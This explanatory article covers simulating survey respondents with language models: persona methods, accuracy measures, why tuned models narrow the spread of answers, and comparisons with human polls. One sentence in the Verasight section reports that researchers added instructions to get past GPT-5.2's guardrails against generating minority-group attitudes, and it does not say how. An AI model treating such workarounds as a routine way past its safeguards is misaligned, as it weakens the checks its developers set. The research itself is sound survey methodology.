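# Simulating people with language models: where it fails, and how personas are built and tested

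## How a language model is asked to answer as a person

Simulating people with language models means giving a model survey questions, experimental tasks or product choices and treating its output as a stand-in for people's answers. Social scientists began doing this in 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3. By 2026 pollsters, retailers, consultancies and political campaigns were trying it too.

Simulated surveys attract interest mostly because they cost very little, and they take only minutes to run. By contrast, one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026). Human respondents are also hard to recruit. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) estimates that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster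 calls or texts. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people.

### From the next word to an answer

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. After "Can you come", the word "home" gets a high probability and "bananas" a tiny one. Developers train the program on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers after each prediction to make the word that actually came next more likely. To write, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature changes how it picks. Near zero, it almost always takes the most likely word, while at 1 it uses the computed probabilities unchanged. Most commercial models also get a second round of training to make them follow instructions and answer questions.

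Because earlier text shifts the probabilities of later text, a description of a person at the top shifts the answers below it. That description is the persona: a written account of a real or invented person that the model is told to answer as. Here is an invented prompt of the usual kind:

> You are a 58-year-old retired bus driver in Leeds. You own your home and drive most days. Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre at rush hour? Choose one: strongly oppose, oppose, support, strongly support.

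A model might return "Oppose". If the persona is instead a 24-year-old student who cycles everywhere, "Support" becomes more likely. Each answer is a continuation that fits the description, given all the text the model trained on, and not the opinion of an actual bus driver or student. A model answering under a persona is called a simulated respondent.

The researcher still has to decide what counts as the answer. They can record a single reply, run the prompt 100 times and count the replies, read the model's probabilities for the four options directly, or ask it what percentage of such people would choose each option. Two teams using the same model and personas can get different results if they choose different methods. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes tests by Nicole Meister and colleagues in which the model's internal probabilities matched human answers poorly.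 Asking the model to play 30 people at once, or to state the distribution in words, gave more human-like variation.

### Writing the persona and answering as it

To answer as a person, a language model needs a written description of that person, called a persona. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, argue that earlier research on bias studied how models answer as personas but didn't examine how the personas were written. Their sample persona is a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan who earns $185,000, votes Democrat, has a score on each of five personality traits and taps his feet when concentrating. Census tables can supply the age, sex, race and state, but researchers often let a language model fill in much of the rest.

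Error can enter at either step, and it is impossible to tell which from the final percentage. Suppose that half of a city's residents own their homes and half rent, and that 30% of owners and 60% of renters support the rush-hour charge, so true support is 45%. If a model writes the personas and makes only a quarter of them owners, the simulation reports 52.5%, even if every persona answers exactly as its real counterparts would. The simulation also reports 52.5% if the personas are accurate but the model overstates support among renters at 75%. Fixing the first error requires better population data, while fixing the second requires a different model or prompt. The errors can also cancel. If only a quarter of the personas are owners and the model understates support among renters at 50%, the simulation reports the correct 45% even though both steps are wrong.

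### Silicon samples, digital twins and simulated users

A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents meant to stand for a population, such as American adults or a chain's customers. Researchers use silicon samples to try out a questionnaire, estimate how many human participants a study needs, or choose among several designs. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish this exploratory use from a more ambitious one, in which a researcher shows that simulated and human answers agree in one setting and then relies on the simulation alone in a related one. Advocates of the second use want to survey elites, small minorities or people of the past, or to use questionnaires too long for human respondents to tolerate. A mistake in a pilot does little harm, because a study with human participants follows. For people of the past, there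 is no human data to check the simulation against, so a mistake may never be discovered.

A digital twin simulates one real person. The researcher gives the model that person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript and asks how the person would answer a new question. Researchers can then compare each simulated answer with the person's own, which they cannot do with a silicon sample of invented people. Companies use twins as panels they can question repeatedly.

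A simulated user plays the human side of a conversation or task, often to test another AI system. An airline might have a model pose as a customer with a cancelled flight to test its booking assistant. Li and colleagues list recommendation systems and web testing among the business applications of personas. A simulated user has to behave realistically throughout the interaction, including in when it gets annoyed or gives up, so matching people's multiple-choice answers is weak evidence that it is realistic.

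### Origins

The term "silicon sample" comes from Argyle and colleagues' *Out of One, Many* (*Political Analysis*, 2023; preprint 2022). They took real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and turned each one's recorded background into a short first-person story with details such as race, age, party and ideology. GPT-3 was built to continue text, so they ended the story partway through a sentence about the respondent's vote and let the model finish it. Using real backgrounds largely removed persona writing as a source of error.

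Argyle and colleagues report that GPT-3's answers gave a Republican share of 39.1% for the 2012 election, compared with 40.4% among the human respondents. The figures are close, but the test was lenient because the backstories included party and ideology, which strongly predict how an American votes.

Argyle and colleagues defined algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those in human groups. They set four criteria. First, readers should be unable to tell the generated text from human text. Second, they should be able to infer the persona's background from the answers. Third, the answers should follow naturally from the backstory. Fourth, the relationships among attitudes, background and behaviour should match those in human data. A convincing caricature could meet the first three, since a stereotyped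 Republican is easy to recognise as a Republican. Only the fourth requires comparison with survey data, and much of the later dispute concerns it.

In a 2023 working paper, the economist John Horton proposed treating a language model as *Homo silicus*, a counterpart to *Homo economicus*, the idealised rational agent of economic theory. Researchers could give the model preferences and information and observe what it did. The current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023, revised February 2026), replaces most of the original GPT-3 results. One experiment reuses a 1986 question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the original respondents, from Toronto and Vancouver, called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues put a political identity before the question, from "You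 are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", and collected 100 answers from GPT-4 for each of six identities and four price rises.

Left-leaning personas always judged the original increase unfair, while conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were identical, far more agreement than one would expect from 100 real people. Nobody recorded the politics of the Canadian sample, so there is no correct mix of personas for reproducing the 82%. Horton and colleagues accept this, and consider such simulations closer to economic theory than to data, with findings that still need to be confirmed with people. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the documentation for their simulation software, and Horton advises the AI company Anthropic.

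Also in 2023, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, proposed the "Turing Experiment", in which a model must reproduce a known finding across a representative sample of participants instead of passing for a single person. These studies made it possible to measure the gap between simulated and human responses, and newer models have not closed it. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of producing silicon samples with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The quick way did as well or better, but both differed meaningfully from the human samples.

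### Who sells and uses simulated respondents

The best-funded seller is Simile, a California company that came out of Stanford research on digital twins. In July 2026 it announced $200 million in new funding at a valuation of $2 billion, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. Simile built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people and later added data from a few million more. The pharmacy chain CVS Health, whose venture arm has invested in Simile, used 400,000 of its "agentic twins" to study why patients do not take their medicine. Simile charges partly by the number of agents. Although a larger sample reduces chance error in a human survey, adding simulated respondents does not reduce an error that the model makes for all of them.

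Its competitor Aaru gives thousands of agents an age, income, postcode and gender, and draws on records such as card purchases and food-delivery orders. Aaru's clients include McDonald's, Bayer and the accountancy firm EY, according to *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026). Qualtrics, a large survey-software company, sells synthetic panels and planned to extend them from the United States to five more countries in the first half of 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In a survey of 3,198 market researchers, 69% said they had used synthetic responses in the previous year, according to Research Live's *Researchers predict synthetic responses will dominate in coming years*, but Qualtrics ran the survey and has an interest in a high figure.

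Campaigns have begun to consider using focus groups of simulated voters. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli accepts their use for internal brainstorming but not for decisions such as whether a party should enter an alliance.

Established pollsters are more guarded. Since autumn 2025, Gallup has worked with Simile to build agents from interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel, but Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, rule out using them for Gallup's published population estimates. Pew Research Center does not simulate opinion at all, its vice president Courtney Kennedy said in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne adopted a policy against collecting AI-generated "polls" after one appeared in March 2026 (*Why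 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, 2026). In June, the American Association for Public Opinion Research amended its ethics code, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). Under the amended code, only human beings count as respondents, and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey" and must describe how they produced it.

### The measures

Whether a simulation is accurate depends on what one compares. The examples below continue the invented rush-hour charge.

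| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | The result for the whole sample on one question | 45% of residents support the charge; the simulation gives 52.5%, an error of 7.5 points |
| Subgroup result | The same figure within one part of the sample | 60% of renters support it, and 30% of owners |
| Spread | How much answers differ from one another, often as a standard deviation | On a five-point scale the standard deviation is 1.2 for people and 0.6 for the simulation, a case of narrowed spread |
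| Correlation | How closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | Support for the charge and for bus lanes correlates at 0.4 among people and 0.8 in the simulation |
| Joint distribution | How often attributes occur together | Half of residents rent and half are under 40, yet young renters could make up anything from 0% to 50% of the city |

Correlation between simulated and human treatment effects doesn't measure whether the simulated effects are the right size. A treatment effect is the difference an experiment's intervention makes to the average outcome. If three interventions shift human opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and simulated opinion by 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, even though each simulated effect is twice the human one.

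The conditional mean is the average answer of all real people who fit the same description. The four options in the Leeds prompt can be scored from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). If 100 real people match the bus driver's persona, and 50 of them strongly oppose the charge (1) while 50 support it (3), their conditional mean is 2, or "oppose". A model that returns "oppose" every time matches that average, but none of the 100 people gave that answer, and the model's answers have no spread.

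Wasserstein distance detects that failure by measuring how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the options are ordered and one step apart. Let F₁ be the share of people who chose option 1 or lower, F₂ the share who chose option 2 or lower, and so on, and let G₁, G₂ and so on be the same shares for the simulation. The distance is the sum |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … up to the second-to-last option. For the bus drivers this is |0.5 − 0| + |0.5 − 1| + |1 − 1| = 1, because each simulated answer would have to move one step to match the real distribution. Dividing by the largest possible distance, here three steps, scales the result to between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues report one minus this scaled distance, so a higher score means closer agreement.

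The accuracy of a digital twin is limited by how often people reproduce their own earlier answers, a rate called the test-retest ceiling. If people repeat 80% of their answers two weeks later and their twins match 68%, the twins reach 68 ÷ 80 = 85% of the ceiling. Hullman and colleagues cite 85% of the ceiling for interview-based twins on an American social survey, which is easy to misread as 85% of answers correct. Simile advertises accuracy of 85% to 99%, but these are the company's own figures, as Dina (2026) points out in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*. An accuracy of 85% could mean that the twins matched 85% of individual answers, reached 85% of the ceiling, or came within 15 points of a survey's topline result, so a buyer would need to know which measure the figures refer to.

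## Theoretical reasons to expect simulated answers to differ from human ones

How people answer surveys and how developers train language models give reasons to expect certain errors in simulated answers before anyone compares them with real ones.

### A random draw or a typical answer

Survey researchers regard an answer as partly random. Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that people answer by averaging whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. Someone asked about a rush-hour charge might think of a late bus or last week's parking fine, and may answer differently next month. People of the same age, job and city also disagree. A real respondent is therefore something like a random draw from everyone who fits the same description.

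Most evaluations of silicon samples assume that a simulated respondent is also such a draw. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, instead compare the model to a judge who picks out a few cues in the persona and infers what a person like that would typically say. The comparison comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who separated how well a cue predicts the truth from how much weight a judge gives it. For example, renting a home might only weakly predict support for the charge, yet a judge could treat it as decisive.

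The persona should explain as little of the variation in simulated answers as it does among real people if simulated respondents are random draws, but nearly all of it if the model works like a judge. Suchecki and Florès simulated respondents to the European Social Survey and found a pattern closer to what a judge would produce.

A model can distort a survey even when it correctly judges what is typical of every group. In the invented city, which has equal numbers of renters and owners, this could happen if the model always gave each group's most common answer.

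| | Real residents | Random draws from the correct distributions | Each group's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters in favour | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Owners in favour | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Gap between the groups | 30 points | 30 points | 100 points |
| Topline | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Share of variation that renting or owning explains | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| Simulated answers that match the individual resident | – | 55% | 65% |

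The overall result is off by only five points, which many buyers would accept, even though the simulation has turned a moderate disagreement between renters and owners into a total one. Giving each person their group's most common answer is also more accurate for individuals than drawing answers at random in proportion to the group's views. The most common answer matches 60% of renters and 70% of owners, an average of 65%. A random draw matches a renter's answer when both support the charge (0.6 × 0.6) or both oppose it (0.4 × 0.4), which comes to 52%. For owners the figure is 58%, so the average is 55%.

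If a share p of a group supports a policy, answers drawn at random in that proportion match individuals' answers at a rate of p² + (1 − p)². Always giving the majority answer matches at a rate equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, which is at least as high. A developer who selects models for individual accuracy will therefore tend to favor models that give the majority answer over models that reproduce the group's distribution of answers.

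On a numerical scale, a model that gives everyone their group's mean answer gets the overall average and the differences between groups exactly right, and loses only the disagreement within each group. That loss matters most when simulated people interact, because a few unusual individuals can change what a crowd does. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that models' tendency to act as an "average persona" limits what researchers can learn from simulated societies.

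### Preference training and the loss of variety

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word, which means matching the frequencies in text rather than judging which answer is best. If 60% of the continuations of a passage are "support" and 40% are "oppose", the model scores best by giving exactly those probabilities, because the scoring heavily penalises a low probability for a word that then appears. Sampled at a temperature of 1, such a model would answer "support" about 60% of the time and "oppose" about 40%.

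The second round of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has a different goal. Raters compare a model's replies, and developers adjust the model towards the ones the raters prefer. In the standard formulation, the ideal model multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its rating, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the factor for "support" is 20 times the factor for "oppose", a 60:40 split becomes 1,200:40, or about 97% "support". *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round's objective as covering every answer people give and the second's as seeking one highly rated answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, notes that base models' probabilities are often well calibrated, meaning they match real frequencies, and that RLHF can destroy this calibration.

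In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), Park, Schoenegger and Zhu reran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5. They could not analyse six of them because the model gave the same answer every time or almost every time to questions about politics, economics and morality. They called this the "correct answer" effect. In one follow-up test, changing the demographic details in the prompt did not shift the answer. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF reduced the variety of a model's output compared with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to imitate example replies. Suchecki and Florès consider this a plausible but unproven cause of the low variety in their own data.

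Newer tests compare base models directly with their tuned versions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used tasks that involve no opinions. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it returned A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in about half of calls.

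They then ran similar tasks on three smaller base models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their tuned versions. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. It averaged about 0.2 for the base models and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. One of the tuned models, from Mistral, had not undergone RLHF, so preference training cannot be the only cause. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released the model from every training stage, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after imitation training, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Further pretraining did not cause a similar rise in a Qwen model.

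*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same effect with 59 Pew Research Center questions about the economy. Three pairs of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, each with a base and a tuned version, answered as individual respondents. The base model came closer to the human distribution in every pair. The tuned models roughly doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, as the example of renters and owners would predict. The base models shrank those differences to about 70% of their true size. Measured by total variation distance, they were closer to the human answers than an even split across the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons. Base models therefore distort individual answers less than tuned models do, but they are still not very accurate. Outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on the leading laboratories' best models,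 because the laboratories do not release the base versions.

Tuning also has benefits. Across 13 pairs of models, Hu and colleagues found that tuned versions did better than base versions on questions where most people agree, by up to 40 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The advantage shrank steadily as human disagreement grew and disappeared at the equivalent of a 76–24 split on a yes/no question. Base models did better on more evenly divided questions. Some of the difference may come from the method of asking, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' internal probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. If the pattern holds, simulations will be worst on contested questions, the ones pollsters most want to ask.

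### Who wrote the training text

Even a base model that matched its training text perfectly would reflect the people who wrote that text rather than the people being simulated. Most 58-year-old bus drivers, for example, have never written online about congestion charges, and those who have probably feel strongly about them. Much of what a model learns about bus drivers also comes from other people's descriptions of them.

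*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models over-represented the opinions of wealthy, young and liberal people in Western countries. It adds that internet text records what people say online, which can differ from what they do. Naming a group in a persona can widen the gap between simulated and human answers. A persona that begins with someone's race, for example, may lead the model to write more like blog posts about race and less like members of that group talking about an everyday subject such as parking.

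These problems should produce errors in a consistent direction. The errors should be larger for groups that write little, and larger for behaviour than for stated opinion. Hu and colleagues found that models reproduced survey opinions better than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. This fits the prediction about behaviour, although safety training could also explain the poor results on moral dilemmas.

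### Recall of published results

Training text includes published social science, so a model that reproduces the 1986 finding about snow shovels may only be repeating published accounts of that study. Unlike the other faults, this recall raises the simulation's score when researchers test it against known results, but it doesn't help when a company asks about a product that nobody has studied.

If models succeeded mostly by recalling results from their training data, their accuracy should fall sharply on experiments they could not have seen. But GPT-4 predicted studies published after its training about as well as older ones, according to Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects*. Luke Hewitt, who led that work, warns that newer models are harder to check because their training data includes more recent studies and some of them search the web. Researchers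 may need to test these models on an archive of experiments that have never been online. Anthis and colleagues recommend that researchers publicly register a simulation's predictions, alongside those of human experts, before collecting the human data.

### Changing one thing in a prompt changes others

Recall matters less if a model can work out the effect of a new price or message by reasoning. Gui and Toubia argue in the working paper *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, revised 2025) that the usual way of simulating an experiment prevents a model from doing this, however good the model is.

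In an experiment with people, a researcher randomly assigns shoppers to see different prices. Their incomes, habits and memories of past prices were set before the experiment and are the same on average in every group, so any average difference in purchases must come from the price. With a simulated shopper, the prompt gives only a product and a price, and the model fills in everything else from what usually goes with that price. A high price for cola tends to go with an expensive shop, or with a year when every brand costs more. When the researcher raises the price in the prompt, the implied shop and shopper therefore change as well.

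Gui and Toubia showed this with GPT-4o-mini and 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal one. They first asked the model to fill in missing details about the shopping scenario. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher values for the price the shopper had paid last time, the price of a rival brand and even the number of days before the product expired. They then asked whether the shopper would buy. As the price rose, simulated demand first rose and then fell, even when the zero price was excluded, whereas demand fell among about 1,000 Americans who answered similar questions.

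The size of the error follows from a standard formula. Let D be the price, β the true effect on purchases of raising it by a dollar, and U everything else that affects purchases. The simulation then recovers

β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D),

where the second term measures how far those other influences move with the price. In a randomised experiment they do not move with it, and the term is zero. Suppose an extra dollar on cola cuts the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, while an extra dollar on the rival brand raises it by 10. If the model's implied rival price goes up by 80 cents for every dollar on the cola, simulated demand falls by only 10 − 8 = 2 points per dollar. A company relying on that figure would set its price far too high.

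Gui and Toubia also give a short proof that better models cannot remove the problem. The prompt "The price is $9; do you buy?" could mean "What happens if a researcher sets the price at $9?" or "What do people do when the price happens to be $9?" The two questions have different correct answers but share the same prompt, so any model that gets one right gets the other wrong. The proof does not establish which one a model will get wrong, and a model that always treated such prompts as experiments would work well for experimenters. But models learn mostly from text about ordinary life, which favours the second reading.

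In *The Illusion of Intervention*, a Google DeepMind study, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to other settings and proposed a check. After the treatment, the researcher asks the simulated respondent about something the treatment could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between conditions, the experiment has compared two different populations. Lin and colleagues gave simulated respondents an age and a sex, then showed them one of two leading statements before a political question. The supposedly fixed traits shifted in every family of models they tested, including Google's Gemma 4. Their check also included political ideology and answers to other political questions, which a leading statement might change in real people too, so shifts in race or citizenship are clearer evidence that the populations differed.

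Adding detail to a prompt can bring simulated answers closer to human ones, but it also makes the model give weight to each detail mentioned. In Gui and Toubia's study, demographic details brought the simulated demand curves closer to the human ones but did not fix them. When the prompt included a rival's price, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never otherwise, whereas many real shoppers don't look at the rival's price at all.

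Gui and Toubia measured this trade-off using another panel's answers to the same pricing questions. With 14 demographic details in the persona, simulated purchase rates differed from the human ones by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Adding a score for how freely the person spends reduced the error to 9.7 points, but adding further traits, such as financial literacy and attitudes to the environment, raised it back to about 20. Lin and colleagues likewise found that generic demographics sometimes made the populations less comparable. Details chosen for the question at hand usually helped, though GPT-OSS-20B barely improved in conversations about books and films.

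Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. In their revised prompt, they explain that the price is random, give its range and add that each customer sees only one price. This reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% for every GPT model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. But they also changed the model's role from answering as a customer to predicting as an expert on customers, and the midpoint of the range reveals the normal price. Either change could account for some of the gain.

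The remaining error was also large. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 53 percentage points to 40. Training the model on human answers about other product categories cut it to 13 points without the explanation and 11 with it, so the human data accounted for most of the reduction. The explanation mattered more when the training data also included Amazon purchase records from outside any experiment, with an error of 23 points without it and 12 with it.

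### How much is correctable

Anthis and colleagues accept most of these faults but argue that researchers have barely begun to use the available remedies. They are optimistic partly because of evidence that models contain a great deal of social knowledge. For example, when Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew questions persona by persona, its total variation distance from the human results was 0.46. The distance fell to 0.22 when they asked it what percentage of people would choose each option, which suggests that the usual persona method fails to capture much of the information the model has.

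More knowledgeable models also tend to simulate better. Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between simulation scores and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored only 41 out of 100, where 0 is no better than predicting an even split across the options. Letting models reason for longer barely changed the results.

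The narrow spread of simulated answers seems at least partly fixable. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), further training on survey answers raised their average variance from 0.06 to 0.09, against 0.10 among people. The distributions still had the wrong shape, and a statistical test distinguished simulated answers from human ones on almost all of the 22 questions. Jang and colleagues cut GPT-4o's error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36 by varying the wording and the order of the options between calls. Raising the temperature, which Anthis and colleagues suggest trying, is less promising, because restoring a 70–30 split on some of Jang and colleagues' tasks would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's limit is 2.

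Anthis is less confident that two other faults can be fixed. Models can produce humanlike answers through processes very unlike human thinking, and they can fail in unfamiliar settings. He told Stanford University that fixing these faults may require a general theory of how language models work, which does not exist. For now, he and his colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies.

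Asking a model for percentages produces no individual respondents. A researcher who learns that 45% of residents support the charge cannot see whether those supporters also want more bus lanes, or put them in a simulated public meeting. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that where no human survey exists, nobody can check the percentages in advance.

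## Comparisons with population surveys, one question at a time

The most direct way to check a silicon sample is to ask real people the same question and compare the answers. Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that surveys the American public, published such a comparison in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared digital twins with high-quality polls and concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

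A second chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), reports that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A model that gives each group its most common answer would produce both patterns. It would exaggerate the gap between groups whose majorities disagree, as in the earlier example of renters and owners. When the majorities agree, the gap vanishes. If 60% of renters and 80% of owners find the buses too slow, the model's simulated figure would be 100% for both.

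Pew has a stake in this question, since surveying people is its main work. But earlier university studies, which used older models, found much the same faults.

### The first warnings

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as personas with demographic and political details, rating how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those in the American National Election Studies, but the simulated ratings varied less than the human ones. Small changes in the wording of the prompt changed the results. The same prompt also gave significantly different answers three months later, so a pollster who repeated the simulation could mistake a change in the model for a change in public opinion.

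If simulated answers vary less than people's answers do, they can mislead a researcher even when their average is right. Suppose a researcher uses a silicon sample to decide how many people an experiment needs, and expects a message to raise support by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The standard deviation is 1.2 among people and 0.6 in the simulation, so the effect is 0.25 standard deviations for people and 0.5 for the simulation. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16 ÷ d² participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That is 256 per group using the human figure and 64 using the simulated one, so a researcher who relied on the simulation would recruit a quarter of the people needed.

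Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers on any one topic were strongly biased and varied little, but that the direction of the bias changed unpredictably from topic to topic. They called this "machine bias". It is harder to correct than the consistent lean towards particular social groups' views that many critics had expected. If a model were always five points too favourable to liberal positions, a pollster could subtract five points. But when a model is eight points too high on one question and six too low on the next, the pollster can only find the right correction by asking people. Those two errors average just one point, so a seller who reported only the average lean across many questions could make the model look almost unbiased.

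Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) asked four models to write free-form answers as members of demographic groups, and compared them with answers from 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. For some groups, the models' answers were more like outsiders' imitations of the group than like what its members wrote about themselves. A company that asked simulated blind customers about its website might therefore get a sighted person's idea of blindness. The models' answers also varied less than those of real members, and a survey's overall results may not reveal either problem.

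### Which questions come out right

The most detailed figures on newer models come from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so benefits if simulations do badly. It publishes its prompts and its error for each question, so its work is easier to check than most sellers' claims.

Morris and Leff (2026) invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions for *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, and Verasight put the questions to 2,000 American adults. Morris and Leff then wrote a persona for each respondent, with details such as age, race, income, state, party and 2024 vote, and had GPT-5.2 answer as that person. They had to add instructions to get past the model's guardrails against generating attitudes for minority groups.

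Across 52 single-answer questions, the simulated share choosing each option differed from the survey's by an average of 14.5 percentage points. The average error was smallest for politics, at 12.1 points, and largest for health care, at 23.4. The simulation came within 2.5 points on whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable and within 3.8 on whether people would visit a theme park called "Trump Land". It was off by 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees and by 30 on people's own experiences of inadequate medical care.

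Morris and Leff explain the worst results by saying that demographics barely predict the answers to such questions. That would explain why the model gets individuals wrong, but not why the overall percentage is wrong. If 30% of every group had received poor care, a model that answered "yes" 30% of the time for everyone would get every group's percentage right. For the overall percentage to be far off, the model must either have learned the wrong rate or give nearly everyone the more common answer.

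Morris and Leff also found that the simulation tended to overstate support for unpopular options and understate it for popular ones. For every extra 10 points of human support, simulated support rose by only 8.2. They take this to mean that the model moves towards an even split when it is uncertain, which seems to contradict Pew's near-universal answers. But a model that is far too confident can produce the same figure. Suppose people split 70–30 on every question, and the model always answers unanimously, choosing the majority's option on two thirds of the questions. The options that 70% of people chose would average 67% in the simulation, and those that 30% chose would average 33%. Simulated support would then rise by 8.3 points for every 10, even though no single result was near an even split.

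Morris and Leff left questions that allowed several answers out of their main analysis because the model did so badly on them. One asked which animals, from a house cat to a velociraptor, respondents could beat in an unarmed fight. The model usually ticked only one or two options, and sometimes ticked "none of the above" alongside another option. It never chose 24 of the 77 options across all such questions. Real respondents had picked one of those 40% of the time.

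In June 2026, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best simulated poll they could. They drew 1,000 people from US census records, which supplied real combinations of age, race, education, income and place. Census records don't include politics, so the researchers used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and source of news. They then asked GPT-5.4 to reason about each person and give a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions. Verasight calls these simulated people digital twins, but they are a silicon sample in the sense used here, because their political views are statistical guesses rather than copies of one real person's opinions.

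The average error was 6.6 points per answer option. That measure makes questions with many options look easier, because it spreads the same total error over more answers. Multiplying it by half the number of options gives the total variation distance, which the last column below shows for Verasight's figures.

| Question | Options | Average error per option (points) | Share of answers that would have to change |
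|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Approval of President Trump | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Whether the Iran operation is a good use of money | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Higher taxes on corporations and high earners | 6 | 6.1 | 18% |
| Trade-off between taxes, spending and the deficit | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Considering a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
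| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

The taxes question does better than the deportation question on the per-option measure, but worse after adjusting for the number of options. The adjustment also widens the gap between the best and worst questions, from about sevenfold to about twelvefold.

Morris and colleagues compared these errors with the sampling error of a real poll. They repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from their own interviews and measured how much each sample's results differed from the full set's. On presidential approval and the vote for Congress, the simulation was nearly as accurate as one of these samples. But pollsters constantly publish new figures on both questions, so a client has little need for simulated ones.

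They say that the method works when party loyalty largely determines the answer and does poorly on recent events and unfamiliar trade-offs. The table only partly supports this. Deportation is among the most partisan issues in American politics, yet the simulation was off by 9.2 points. It did much better on the Iran operation, a recent event, than on the Venezuela strike. Both questions described the event, but the Iran question asked for a judgement, which the model could base on party. The Venezuela question asked how much the respondent had heard, which is hard to infer from the description or the respondent's party.

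### Larger samples, more detail and newer models

Increasing the sample from 500 simulated respondents to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a poll of real people on a question that divides opinion evenly, the same increase would cut the typical chance error from 2.2 points to 0.7.

It is unclear how much of the simulation's error came from the language model and how much from the predicted political views. Morris and colleagues found that the predicted views missed the real national totals by about 3.6 points, subtracted this from the simulation's 6.6-point error and attributed the remaining 3 points to the model. The subtraction assumes that a one-point error in, say, the share of Democrats causes a one-point error in support for making Washington, DC a state. It could cause a much smaller error or cancel out another one.

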